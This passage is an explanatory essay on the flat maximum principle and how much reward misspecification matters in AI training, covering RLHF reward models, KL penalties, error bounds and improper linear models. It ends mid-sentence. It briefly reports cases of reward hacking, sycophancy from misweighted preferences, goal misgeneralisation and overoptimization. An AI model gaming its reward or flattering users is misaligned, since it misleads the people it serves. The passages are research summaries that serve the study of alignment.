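# The flat maximum principle and how much reward misspecification matters

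## What is the question, and which ideas does it need?

The flat maximum principle is a finding from decision analysis, the field that puts numbers on probabilities and values to choose well under uncertainty. It holds that the payoff is often nearly flat around the best choice, so someone who gets the weights, probabilities or cutoffs behind a decision moderately wrong usually ends up with almost as much as someone who gets them exactly right. The psychologists Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) treated the principle fairly generally in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* and remarked that others had already rediscovered it, "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

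Reward misspecification occurs in artificial intelligence when developers train a system to earn a numerical reward that differs from what people actually want. The usual warning about it runs contrary to the flat maximum principle. Van Roy (2025) begins his lecture notes, *Reward Learning*, with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and so lost his food, water and daughter. Van Roy then argues that even a slight error in a reward can lead to severe misalignment.

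So moderate errors do little harm in some cases, while slight errors can be disastrous in others. Anyone deciding how carefully to specify an AI system's objective needs to know which kind of case they face. If the decision analysts' finding carries over, a rough reward will often be good enough. If it doesn't, the prospects are poor, because every reward fitted to human judgements is wrong somewhere.

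### Value, weights and loss

The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The same arithmetic works for things we want less of, such as travel time. A bus that takes 20 minutes on seven days out of ten and 40 minutes on the other three has an expected journey time of 26 minutes.

An *attribute* is one feature of an outcome that matters to its value. For someone choosing a flat to rent, the attributes might be the rent, the commute and how quiet the street is. A *weight* is a number that sets how much one attribute counts in the overall score, which is the sum of each attribute's score times its weight. A renter with weights of 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for quiet cares as much about rent as about the other two combined.

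The *true objective* is the function that ranks outcomes as the people concerned would, though nobody can write it down. For the renter, it is the ranking she would give after living in every flat for a year. She can't know that ranking, so she makes a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet is a *proxy*, a function that someone optimizes in place of the true objective. *Misspecification* is any difference between the two.

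Suppose she has two flats to choose from and scores them out of ten. The first gets 8 for rent, 5 for commute and 6 for quiet; the second gets 6, 9 and 4. By her true weights the first flat is worth 6.7 and the second 6.5. But her spreadsheet has weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which put the second flat ahead by 6.8 to 6.4, so she takes it. Her *loss* is the true value of the best available choice minus that of the choice she made, here 0.2. Her *relative loss* is the loss divided by the true value of the best available choice, about 3 percent.

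Relative loss needs careful handling because it depends on where the scale has its zero. If the renter's present flat is worth 6.0 on the same scale, she could have gained 0.7 by moving but gained only 0.5. Measured from 6.0, her relative loss is 29 percent, although the flats are the same. Such ratios are still common in the study of decisions. In *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, Weber (2025) considers decisions with several criteria and unknown weights, and looks for the option with the highest worst-case share of the attainable maximum across all the weights that might be right.

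A further difficulty with measuring everything from the optimum is that a result below it may still be a benefit. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this point in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, and note that theoretical work on misspecification quite often measures from the optimum. They propose as one reference value the outcome people would get if nobody deployed the system. Performance below that baseline is detrimental but not necessarily catastrophic, as in their example of a robot that knocks over a vase. The baseline matters for any statement about small losses, because a system that delivers 70 where 100 was possible is useful if people would have had 60 without it and harmful if they would have had 80.

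### How an AI system gets a learned objective

In chess, a designer can write the reward down, and Van Roy gives it as 1 for a win, −1 for a defeat and 0 for every other position. Nobody can do the same for a helpful answer or a good summary. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" and compare the problem to drafting contracts. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties do not mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Reward designers also cannot think of every circumstance, they have to stop working at some point, and some of what they want is beyond any known technique.

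The common response is to learn the objective from people's judgements. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then show people pairs of outputs for the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a *reward model* to the answers. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. For InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the optimization.

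The reward model is usually itself a language model, altered so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an output. To fit it, developers assume that the chance of a person preferring output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}$$

Two options with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring option about a 73 percent chance, and a gap of two points about 88 percent. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Since the formula uses only gaps, adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A reward model therefore has no natural zero, and a relative loss computed from its raw scores is meaningless.

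Some rewards come instead from a program that, for example, checks the final answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on a piece of code. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, count these rewards as proxies too, because a checker of final answers usually ignores the steps that led to them, and no set of tests covers everything the code might do.

Developers can use a reward model in two main ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model draws n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If four outputs score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user gets the first one. The language model itself stays unchanged. In *reinforcement learning*, the language model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable.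 This repeats over many rounds.

Left to itself, reinforcement learning can carry a model a long way from where it began. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the *base distribution*, the outputs the system would produce before anyone optimized it against the proxy. The quantity that training maximizes is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

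where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output, $\pi$ the system in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the base distribution and $r$ the reward model. The second average is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). It takes the outputs that the system now produces and averages the logarithm of how many times more probable each has become. It is zero if nothing has changed. A system that used to split evenly between two answers and now always gives the same one has moved by log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty is heaviest when the system favours outputs that it would once hardly ever have produced.

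The number β sets how heavily distance from the starting model counts against score. The ideal solution multiplies each output's base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one, which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as an exponential tilting of the starting model. If one output scores two points above another, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 7 when β is 1 and by about 55 when β is 0.5. These factors are the same whether the two points reflect merit or a mistake in the reward model.

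*Optimization pressure* is how far selection or training moves a system from its base distribution. A larger n or a smaller β raises it. Lambert notes that KL divergence can serve as a common scale for the two methods, since selection also changes which outputs people receive. *Overoptimization* is the stage when the proxy score keeps rising while true value falls.

### Four kinds of error

A proxy can have the wrong weights, as the renter's spreadsheet did. Lambert suggests that chatbots flatter their users for a similar reason. The preference data can give too much weight to a supportive or confident tone and too little to accuracy. Both tone and accuracy belong in the score, so only their weights are wrong.

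A positive weight on a feature with no value of its own is also wrong, because the correct weight is zero. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes the learned reward as a weighted mix, with a share α for true acceptability and the rest for a spurious feature that happened to win comparisons. Such features can get in even when people choose carefully. In Van Roy's example, a diner's choice between two dishes may depend on how each will affect their health later. A model fitted to such choices can assign value to a dish itself when the diner chose it as a means to better health.

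Random noise, by contrast, favours nothing in particular. People who compare outputs get tired or change their minds, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists noise and inconsistency among the ordinary properties of human feedback. Collecting more comparisons averages out some of this noise. The rest becomes a consistent error in the fitted reward model, which gives the same output the same wrong score every time.

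A missing attribute is something people care about that the proxy leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points, and the system found that it could score highly by circling around the targets and never finishing the race. Mathematically, a missing attribute is a weight set to zero, so it could be counted as a wrong weight. In practice the two differ, because a designer who has listed an attribute has at least thought about it and will seldom be off by its full weight. The claim that human value is fragile also rests on omissions, since it means that a future without one component of that value could be worth very little.

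Finally, a reward model may be very accurate on the outputs it was fitted to and arbitrary on outputs that nobody sampled. Developers typically fit a reward model to outputs from the starting model, then use it to score a system that drifts further from that model as training proceeds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a consequence of this shift.

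This last case shows why calling a proxy "slightly wrong" is too vague. *Uniform error* is the largest gap between the proxy and the true objective over all outcomes. *Average error* is the average gap over the base distribution. Suppose a reward model is perfect except on a class of outputs that the base system produces once in a million tries, which it overrates by ten points. Its average error is 0.00001 and its uniform error is 10. Developers can estimate only the average error by sampling outputs and asking people about them. But if training makes those rare outputs common, the average gap over the system's new outputs will grow even though the reward model hasn't changed.

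### The reward and the resulting goal

Even a reward with none of these faults does not determine what goal a trained system will pursue. Training acts on behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour on the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which a system receives an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, from *goal misgeneralisation*, in which it draws the wrong general lesson from its training. In the report's example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

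Language models allow the same ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, from labels that are always right. The system might learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the human engineer would say, and both would fit the training data. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) deliberately produced such a case by using training questions whose correct answer was always option A. Although every label was accurate, the model learned to choose answers by their position.

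The flat maximum principle does not apply to failures like these. It compares the choice that is best by the proxy with the choice that is actually best, so it assumes the chooser maximizes the proxy. Evidence that a reward is nearly right is reassuring about a trained system only to the extent that the system keeps pursuing that reward in new situations.

### What the cost of an error depends on

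For a system that does pursue its proxy, how much an error matters depends on the kind of error, the options available and the optimization pressure. Shang and colleagues make the related point that, for language models, a proxy's distance from the truth is a poor guide to its usefulness unless one also considers the model's starting behaviour and the learning algorithm.

The renter's search shows how the three interact. Suppose her spreadsheet leaves out noise, which is a missing attribute. If all the flats on her list are about equally quiet, the omission does no harm. If the list also includes a cheap flat above a nightclub, the same spreadsheet may well rank it first, so the options matter as much as the flaw. Pressure depends on how hard she searches for a high score. If she views three flats suggested by a friend, she will probably never come across the one above the nightclub. If an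 agent searches the whole city for the highest spreadsheet score, the agent will tend to find flats that are cheap because of something the spreadsheet leaves out.

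## Why do moderate errors often cost so little?

Winterfeldt and Edwards came to flat maxima through a problem in the psychology of perception. An experimenter who asks people whether they heard a faint tone cannot directly observe what they heard, so from the mid-1950s many experimenters paid for correct answers. If people want the money and careful reporting earns the most, their answers should be a good guide to what they perceived. Winterfeldt and Edwards called this "validation by cupidity" and thought it the best method psychologists had.

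They worried that the money might not motivate subjects much. They imagined one subject, the ant, who works out the most profitable way to respond, and another, the grasshopper, who barely pays attention, naming them after Aesop's fable. Payment motivates careful responses only if the grasshopper earns much less than the ant. They argued that the difference is often small, because expected value "changes only slightly with large deviations from optimal values". They expected this wherever the response lies on a continuum or depends on a cutoff along one. The earlier discoveries they cite include studies of how to reward probability forecasts and of when to stop gathering evidence.

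### A cutoff in the wrong place

In their main example, a subject looks at two objects and says which is brighter. Suppose she gets 1 cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Each look leaves her with some probability that the first object is the brighter, and she answers "first" whenever that probability is above a cutoff $p$. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely to come up, her expected earnings per trial, in cents, are

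$$EV(p)=\tfrac12+p-p^2$$

The best cutoff is 1/2, which earns her 0.75. With a cutoff of 1/4, she sometimes answers "first" even when she thinks the second object is almost three times as likely to be brighter. Despite this apparently serious mistake, she still earns 0.6875, about 8 percent less than with the best cutoff. If she picks a new cutoff at random on every trial, she earns about 11 percent less than with the best cutoff.

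The wrong cutoff costs little because it changes few answers, and those answers were close calls. It changes her answer only when her probability falls between 1/4 and 1/2, which happens on a quarter of trials. At a probability of 0.45, for example, the worse answer still has a 45 percent chance of being right, against 55 percent for the better one. The worse answer costs her a quarter of a cent on average over the affected trials, so the average loss over all trials is 1/16 of a cent, or 0.0625. The loss in cents is the square of the cutoff's distance from the best one. Halving that distance would cut the loss to a quarter, because half as many answers would change and each would cost half as much on average.

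The same calculation applies to a subject who is wrong about the rewards. Suppose she believes that a correct "first" pays 1.5 cents and a correct "second" pays half a cent, when in fact both pay 1 cent. Under those beliefs, her best cutoff is 1/4. Her estimate of the relative value of the two answers is off by a factor of three, and using that cutoff lowers her earnings by 8 percent.

The payoff is equally flat when subjects are paid for stated probabilities. Suppose a subject sees an item and reports a probability $r$ that she has seen it before. Under the *quadratic scoring rule* she receives $1-(1-r)^2$ if she has and $1-r^2$ if she hasn't. She does best on average by reporting what she believes, and a report that differs from her belief by $d$ lowers her expected payment by $d^2$. If she believes 70 percent but reports 90 percent, her expected payment falls from 0.79 to 0.75. She could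 also get 0.75 every time by always reporting 50 percent, without looking at the items.

Winterfeldt and Edwards argued that this case is much more general than it looks. In any decision with two possible states of the world and many options, none of them dominated, each option's expected value is a straight line when plotted against the probability of the first state. The best attainable value follows the upper edge of these lines. When the options are numerous and closely spaced, that edge is close to a smooth curve, and each line touches it near the probability for which its option is best. Someone who believes the first state has a 70 percent probability but takes the option suited to 80 percent therefore gets an expected value only slightly below the best attainable. With only a few options, the edge has corners and the argument is weaker.

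Their last main example is a hearing test in which the subject says whether a burst of noise contained a tone. Signal detection theory, the standard model of such tasks, represents what she hears on each trial as a single number, which tends to be higher when there is a tone. The numbers follow a normal curve both with and without the tone, and $d'$ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. She says "yes" whenever the number is above her criterion. With equal payoffs and a tone on half the trials, Winterfeldt and Edwards put the loss from setting the criterion one standard deviation from its best position at "about 10% or less". This is slightly low, as the exact loss reaches about 12 percent when $d'$ is near 2, where correct answers drop from 84 percent of trials to 74. The loss is smaller if the task is very easy, because few sounds then fall near the criterion,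 or very hard, because either answer is then nearly as good as the other.

An error that barely reduces a subject's earnings can still distort an experimenter's measurement of her hearing. Because what she earns is flat near its maximum, she loses less than 10 percent of her earnings if her criterion varies from trial to trial by about one standard deviation. But the same variation will lead the experimenter to estimate a $d'$ of 1.4 when the true figure is 2.0.

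### What the percentages leave out

The 8 percent loss depends on a wrong answer paying nothing. If a wrong answer costs the subject 1 cent instead, the best cutoff is still 1/2, but a cutoff of 1/4 now loses 25 percent.

| Cutoff | Earnings if a wrong answer pays 0 | Relative loss | Earnings if a wrong answer costs 1 cent | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0% | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 1% | 0.48 | 4% |
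| 0.25 | 0.6875 | 8% | 0.375 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 21% | 0.18 | 64% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 33% | 0 | 100% |

The gap in payment between a right and a wrong answer has doubled, which doubles the loss in cents. The percentage has changed only because the zero point has moved, as it did when the renter measured from her present flat. If the experimenter instead pays half a cent for a right answer and charges half a cent for a wrong one, the 1/4 cutoff costs 0.0625 cents, as in the original scheme, but the relative loss is still 25 percent.

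Winterfeldt and Edwards recognized that much of what a subject earns takes no skill, because flipping a coin is right half the time. If the best strategy is right on 60 percent of trials, a coin-flipper earns five-sixths as much. They suggested measuring losses as a percentage of the difference between what guessing and the best strategy earn. On that scale, the 1/4 cutoff loses 25 percent under either payment scheme, and the misplaced criterion in the hearing test loses about 30 percent when $d'$ is 2. These losses are still moderate for such large mistakes, but few people would call them negligible.

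A percentage loss also doesn't show how much money is at stake. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand doesn't change the relative loss, but it makes the loss in money a thousand times larger. Winterfeldt and Edwards point out that 1 percent of a billion-dollar decision is still ten million dollars. For experimenters who wanted subjects to try harder, they recommended raising the payments, since "no one pays off in RELs" (relative expected losses).

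They drew two conclusions of very different strength. The first was that eliciting exactly the right probabilities and payoffs matters little, even though decision analysts spend much of their time doing so. Thirty years later, *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (Smith and von Winterfeldt, 2004) still counted getting reliable probabilities from experts among the field's central challenges. The second conclusion was that flat maxima help explain how the world keeps functioning despite bad decision-makers. Calculations about one-cent payoffs are weak support for such a broad claim. They also conceded that nobody had yet run the obvious experiments on how people behave when a maximum is flat.

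*Ongoing, rational calibration of reward-driven perceptual biases* later fitted a model to monkeys making perceptual decisions for rewards. In the model, a monkey adjusts its strategy in whichever direction increases its reward and stops once the reward is good enough. The model reproduced the monkeys' final strategies reasonably well, though a rule under which learning gradually slows near the maximum would probably have done so too. Either way, a flat maximum is hard to find by trial and error, because strategies near it earn almost the same reward.

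### Why the loss grows with the square of the error

The general explanation applies beyond perception, to any choice $x$ that can vary continuously, such as a cutoff or a set of cutoffs. Let $u(x)$ be the true value of $x$, and let $x^*$ be the best choice. The chooser instead maximizes a proxy, $u(x)+\varepsilon h(x)$, where $h$ is the shape of the error and $\varepsilon$ is its size.

At the top of a smooth hill the ground is level. A small step $s$ away from $x^*$ therefore costs nothing at first, and the loss comes only from the way the hill curves downward:

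$$u(x^*)-u(x^*+s)\approx\tfrac12\,s^{\mathsf T}Hs$$

Here $H$ is the curvature of $u$ at its peak, with the sign chosen so that a sharper peak has a larger $H$. (With several dimensions $H$ is a matrix.) The error in the proxy does have a slope at $x^*$. Call the gradient of $h$ there $g$. Taking the step $s$ then raises the proxy's error term by about $\varepsilon g^{\mathsf T}s$, so someone maximizing the proxy will keep going until the growing true loss cancels any further gain from the error. That happens at

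$$s\approx\varepsilon H^{-1}g$$

Putting this step into the expression for the loss gives

$$\text{loss}\approx\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,g^{\mathsf T}H^{-1}g$$

The subject with imaginary payoffs provides a check on the formula. Her true earnings have curvature 2, and her false beliefs tilt them by half a cent per unit of $p$. The formula predicts a shift of 1/4 in the cutoff and a loss of 1/16 of a cent, as before. The match is exact because her earnings are quadratic in the cutoff.

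Because the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, an error one-tenth the size does one-hundredth the damage. An error that adds the same amount to every choice has no slope, so it does no damage.

A flatter peak reduces the loss when a chooser misses the best choice by a given distance, which is the case Winterfeldt and Edwards mostly had in mind, but it increases the loss when the chooser's *objective* is wrong by a given amount, because $H$ is in the denominator. The flatter the true objective, the further a small tilt moves the proxy's maximum, and the extra distance more than cancels the gentler slope. Suppose a choice has two dimensions, with curvature 2 in one and 0.02 in the other, and the proxy tilts each by 0.1. The first dimension shifts by 0.05 and loses 0.0025. The second shifts by 5 and loses 0.25, a hundred times as much. Most of the damage may therefore come from a dimension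 along which people are nearly indifferent, if the proxy has a definite preference there.

Statisticians have bounded the error in this approximation. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) studies the equivalent problem of minimizing a strongly convex function (one that curves upward everywhere by at least some fixed amount) after adding a linear tilt. If the tilt is small enough and the curvature doesn't change too quickly nearby, the minimum moves by at most one and a half times the predicted step, in a suitable measure of distance. The prediction's error shrinks with the square of the step. *Sharp bounds in perturbed smooth optimization* (2025) extends the analysis to added errors of any smooth shape, under a further condition on how much they alter the curvature.

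The same pattern appears in control engineering. In a *linear quadratic* problem, a controller steers a system whose next state is a linear function of its present state and the control applied, and the costs are quadratic. The engineer usually has to estimate how the system responds, and the simplest approach is to design the controller as though the estimates were exactly right. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that the extra cost of doing so grows with the square of the estimation error. An earlier analysis of a different method had shown only that its extra cost grew in proportion to the error. The mathematics is of the same kind as for reward misspecification, although the error here is about how the system behaves rather than what is desirable.

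Results like this may hold only for very small errors. The version in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) requires the estimation error to be at most 1/256 divided by the fifth power of the size of a matrix that gives the cost of running the system optimally. If that size is 2, the permitted error is about 0.0001. This limit is a condition of the proof, so the loss need not jump as soon as the error exceeds it.

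### When the formula fails

The derivation relied on four assumptions, each of which can fail: the objective is smooth, the best choice lies inside the permitted range rather than at its edge, the objective has some curvature in every direction, and the error is small enough to keep the proxy's best choice near the true one.

Many choices are between discrete options. When a renter chooses between two apartments, a small error in her spreadsheet either changes nothing or flips the decision. An error just large enough to flip it causes a loss proportional to the error rather than to its square. This hardly matters when the two apartments are almost equally good.

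The best choice may also lie at a limit. If value rises in a straight line up to the most that the rules allow, a small error in the objective does no harm, because the limit still maximizes the proxy. But if the error falls more steeply than the true value rises, the proxy's maximum jumps to the opposite end of the range, where the loss is as large as it can be.

If people are completely indifferent along one dimension, the true objective has no curvature there to limit the effect of an error, so any slope in the proxy will move the choice to the edge of the permitted range. This does no harm if people really are indifferent across the whole range, but it can do a great deal if the true objective was level only near the starting point.

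The remaining assumption matters most for learned rewards. The formula uses only the error's slope at the true best choice, so it doesn't account for errors far away. For example, an objective might have two peaks far apart, one worth 1 and the other 0.3, and a proxy that is perfect around the higher peak but overrates the lower one by 0.8. The proxy's slope error at the best choice is zero, so the formula predicts no loss. But the proxy scores the lower peak at 1.1, so the chooser picks it and the loss is 0.7, however flat the objective is around the higher peak.

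### A guarantee that needs no smoothness

A cruder bound rules such surprises out, provided that the proxy is nearly right everywhere. Suppose the proxy never differs from the true objective by more than $\varepsilon$, for any option. The option it ranks first is then truly worth at least its proxy score minus $\varepsilon$. That score is at least as high as the best option's proxy score, which is in turn no more than $\varepsilon$ below the best option's true value. Adding the two gaps gives

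$$\text{loss}\le 2\varepsilon$$

This bound doesn't depend on smoothness, curvature or the number of options. Its factor of two can't be reduced. If one option is truly better by $2\varepsilon$, but the proxy underrates it by $\varepsilon$ and overrates the other by $\varepsilon$, the two get equal scores and the chooser may take the worse one.

The bound holds even where the second-order formula is useless. For example, an error that ripples up and down every 0.001 units and never exceeds 0.01 in height can have a slope of more than 60 at the best choice. The formula then predicts a loss that is far too large, since the actual loss cannot exceed 0.02.

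Whether a loss of 0.02 is small depends on how much the options differ. If the best and worst differ by only 0.015, a guarantee of losing no more than 0.02 holds even for a proxy that ranks every option backwards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar problem with measuring the distance between two reward functions by their squared differences. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing which behaviour it favours. Two rewards can also be very close and still rank all behaviour in opposite orders. On this account, a useful distance is small if and only if the worst possible loss is small.

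Sequences of decisions need one more step. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so that each counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the proxy misjudges the reward at every step by at most $\varepsilon$, it misjudges the total from any course of action by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the argument for a single decision then gives

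$$\text{loss}\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a reward error of at most $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the loss is at most 2. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the largest possible total is 100, so the worst-case loss is 2 percent of the scale, the same as for a single decision. Without discounting, the error adds up over the steps. For agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, a result in *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) implies that a reward error of at most 0.01 per step over 50 steps causes a loss of at most 1, plus any loss from the planner's imperfect search.

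Errors can also occur in a system's value estimates. Many reinforcement learning systems estimate the long-run value of each available action and take the action with the highest estimate. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994), Singh and Yee proved that if none of these estimates is off by more than $\varepsilon$, the loss is again at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Their proof starts from the state where the system's loss is largest, and calls that loss $L$. Taking the action with the highest estimate there gives up at most $2\varepsilon$, and the loss from the next state onward is at most $L$, discounted by $\gamma$. Therefore $L\le 2\varepsilon+\gamma L$, which rearranges to the bound.

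The guarantee is weaker in this version. An error of 0.01 is tiny when long-run values might be as high as 100, but the possible loss is still 2, or 200 times the error, because the system may repeat its mistake at every step. The true long-run values are also unknown, so $\varepsilon$ can't be measured directly. *Upper bounds on policy loss* gives a version based on a measurable quantity, which is how much the estimates would change if the system updated them once more. If that change is 0.01 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the guaranteed maximum loss is 198, which is uninformative because the total can't exceed 100.

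Singh and Yee warn that a system can fail its task completely and still lose little discounted reward. If the task's only aim is to reach a goal 500 steps away, with a reward of 1 on arrival, a $\gamma$ of 0.99 shrinks that reward to less than 0.01 at the start. A system that never arrives therefore loses less than 0.01, which is well inside the bound.

### Why a small average error is not enough

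The $2\varepsilon$ argument uses the proxy's error on only two options, the best one and the one the proxy ranks highest. The loss is at most the amount by which the proxy underrates the best option plus the amount by which it overrates its top-ranked one. Nobody knows beforehand which two options these will be, so the guarantee requires a small error on every option.

The bound does not hold if the error is averaged over the base distribution. If a reward model overrates one output in a million by ten points, putting the average error into the bound would suggest a loss of at most 0.00002, but a system that searches thoroughly enough to find the overrated output could lose almost ten points. Such a search favours outputs that the proxy overrates, so the error at the chosen output tends to be worse than average, and more so as optimization gets stronger.

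Average error can still support a guarantee if something is known about coverage, meaning how often the training data contain the kind of output that the best policy would produce. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) derives a bound of this sort for language models trained on human preferences with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Both the loss and the best policy are defined with the penalty included. The method deliberately scores outputs cautiously, so that with high probability it does not overrate their advantage over a typical output in the data. That leaves only the danger of underrating what the best policy would do. The resulting bound is the smaller of two quantities:

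$$\text{loss}\le\min\left\{\sqrt{C\,\overline{e^2}},\;\frac{C_\infty\,\overline{e^2}}{\beta}\right\}$$

Here $\overline{e^2}$ is the average squared error over the data and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. $C$ and $C_\infty$ are measures of coverage that grow as the best policy relies more on outputs that are rare in the data.

Suppose the typical error is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1. With perfect coverage, both factors are 1 and the loss is at most 0.001. If both factors are 10,000, the bound rises to 1, even though the measured error hasn't changed. The second quantity contains the squared error because the penalty gives the objective curvature, much as $H$ did in the formula for a smooth peak. So a penalty can restore something like a flat maximum, but it gives only weak protection where the data are sparse.

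Watching a system at work won't necessarily reveal the gap. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which an agent's learned model is exactly right about everything the agent does and wrong only about actions it never tries. An observer cannot tell from any number of ordinary episodes whether the agent lost value because it planned badly or because its model was wrong about one of the untried actions. To find out, someone has to test those actions deliberately.

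## When do the exact weights matter?

A cutoff is a single number, but most objectives combine several attributes, and whoever specifies the objective has to decide how much weight to give each one. In the 1970s, psychologists repeatedly tested how much harm poor weights do and usually found little. Critics replied that the tests concerned prediction, whereas people who weight attributes usually want to choose between options.

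### Crude weights against experts

The tests grew out of an older argument about whether experts or formulas make better predictions. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a weighted sum a *proper* linear model if its weights are chosen to fit the outcome as closely as possible, as in regression. In an *improper* model, the weights are chosen some other way, such as by guessing them, copying them from an expert, making them all equal or drawing them at random.

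Dawes and Corrigan compared these methods in 1974 on five sets of data. In one, 29 clinical psychologists had used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic. In two others, students at the University of Illinois and the University of Oregon had tried to predict the first-year grades of 90 Illinois psychology graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by classmates. The fourth set compared the Oregon admissions committee's ratings of applicants with the faculty's opinion of them some years later. In the last, laboratory subjects had estimated the values of ellipses, and the experimenters calculated the true values from size, shape and greyness.

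The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls in proportion as the other rises. A "model of the judge" is a weighted sum fitted to a judge's predictions and then used in place of the judge. The last two columns show results for regression, first on new cases and then on the cases used to fit the weights.

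| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, predicted at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty opinion | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
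| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

Dawes and Corrigan randomized only the sizes of the weights, drawing them 10,000 times for each data set. They first put all the measures on a common scale, since otherwise a test score of 700 would swamp a grade average of 3.7, and made sure that every measure counted in the right direction. In every data set, the random models did at least as well on average as the judges, and in three of the five they did better than the models of the judges. Equal weights did better still, because averaging many random models produces something close to an equal-weighted score and cancels part of each model's error.

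Psychologists had earlier thought that a model of a judge works because it captures the judge's sound policy and drops the day-to-day inconsistency. If random weights do just as well, the judge's particular weights can't have contributed much. Dawes argued that the experts contributed by picking the measures and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. He and Corrigan wrote that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ...". A study of Hodgkin's disease supports him. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did predict survival.

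Some of the other successful rules are cruder. When 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, they were right about 74 percent of the time on average. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave the right answer 80 percent of the time. In another study, 27 people recorded how often they and their partners made love and how often they argued. The rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments had a correlation of 0.40 with how happy they said they were, though neither rate reliably predicted happiness by itself.

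Experts may find this hard to notice from experience. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, suggest that people stay overconfident partly because many decisions are so insensitive to errors in values and probabilities that the errors are hard to detect.

Equal weights also beat regression on new cases in three of the four sets where Dawes reports both. Regression has to estimate its weights, and with little data it fits them partly to noise. Dawes says it needs 15 or 20 cases per measure. The grade data had only nine per measure. The psychiatric data had 78, and there regression's predictions were clearly better, with a correlation of 0.46 against 0.34 for equal weights. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the outcome's *variance* (the average squared distance from its mean) that the predictions explain, which is about 21 percent for regression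 and 12 percent for equal weights. The table is therefore good evidence that rough weights beat both unaided judgement and weights estimated from too little data. It is weaker evidence that the right weights, if known, would be hardly better than rough ones.

### Why different weights give similar scores

The similarity between two weighted scores depends on the two sets of weights and on how the attributes vary together. Put the attributes on a common scale, write $w$ and $v$ for the two lists of weights, and let $R$ be the table of correlations between the attributes. The correlation between the scores is then

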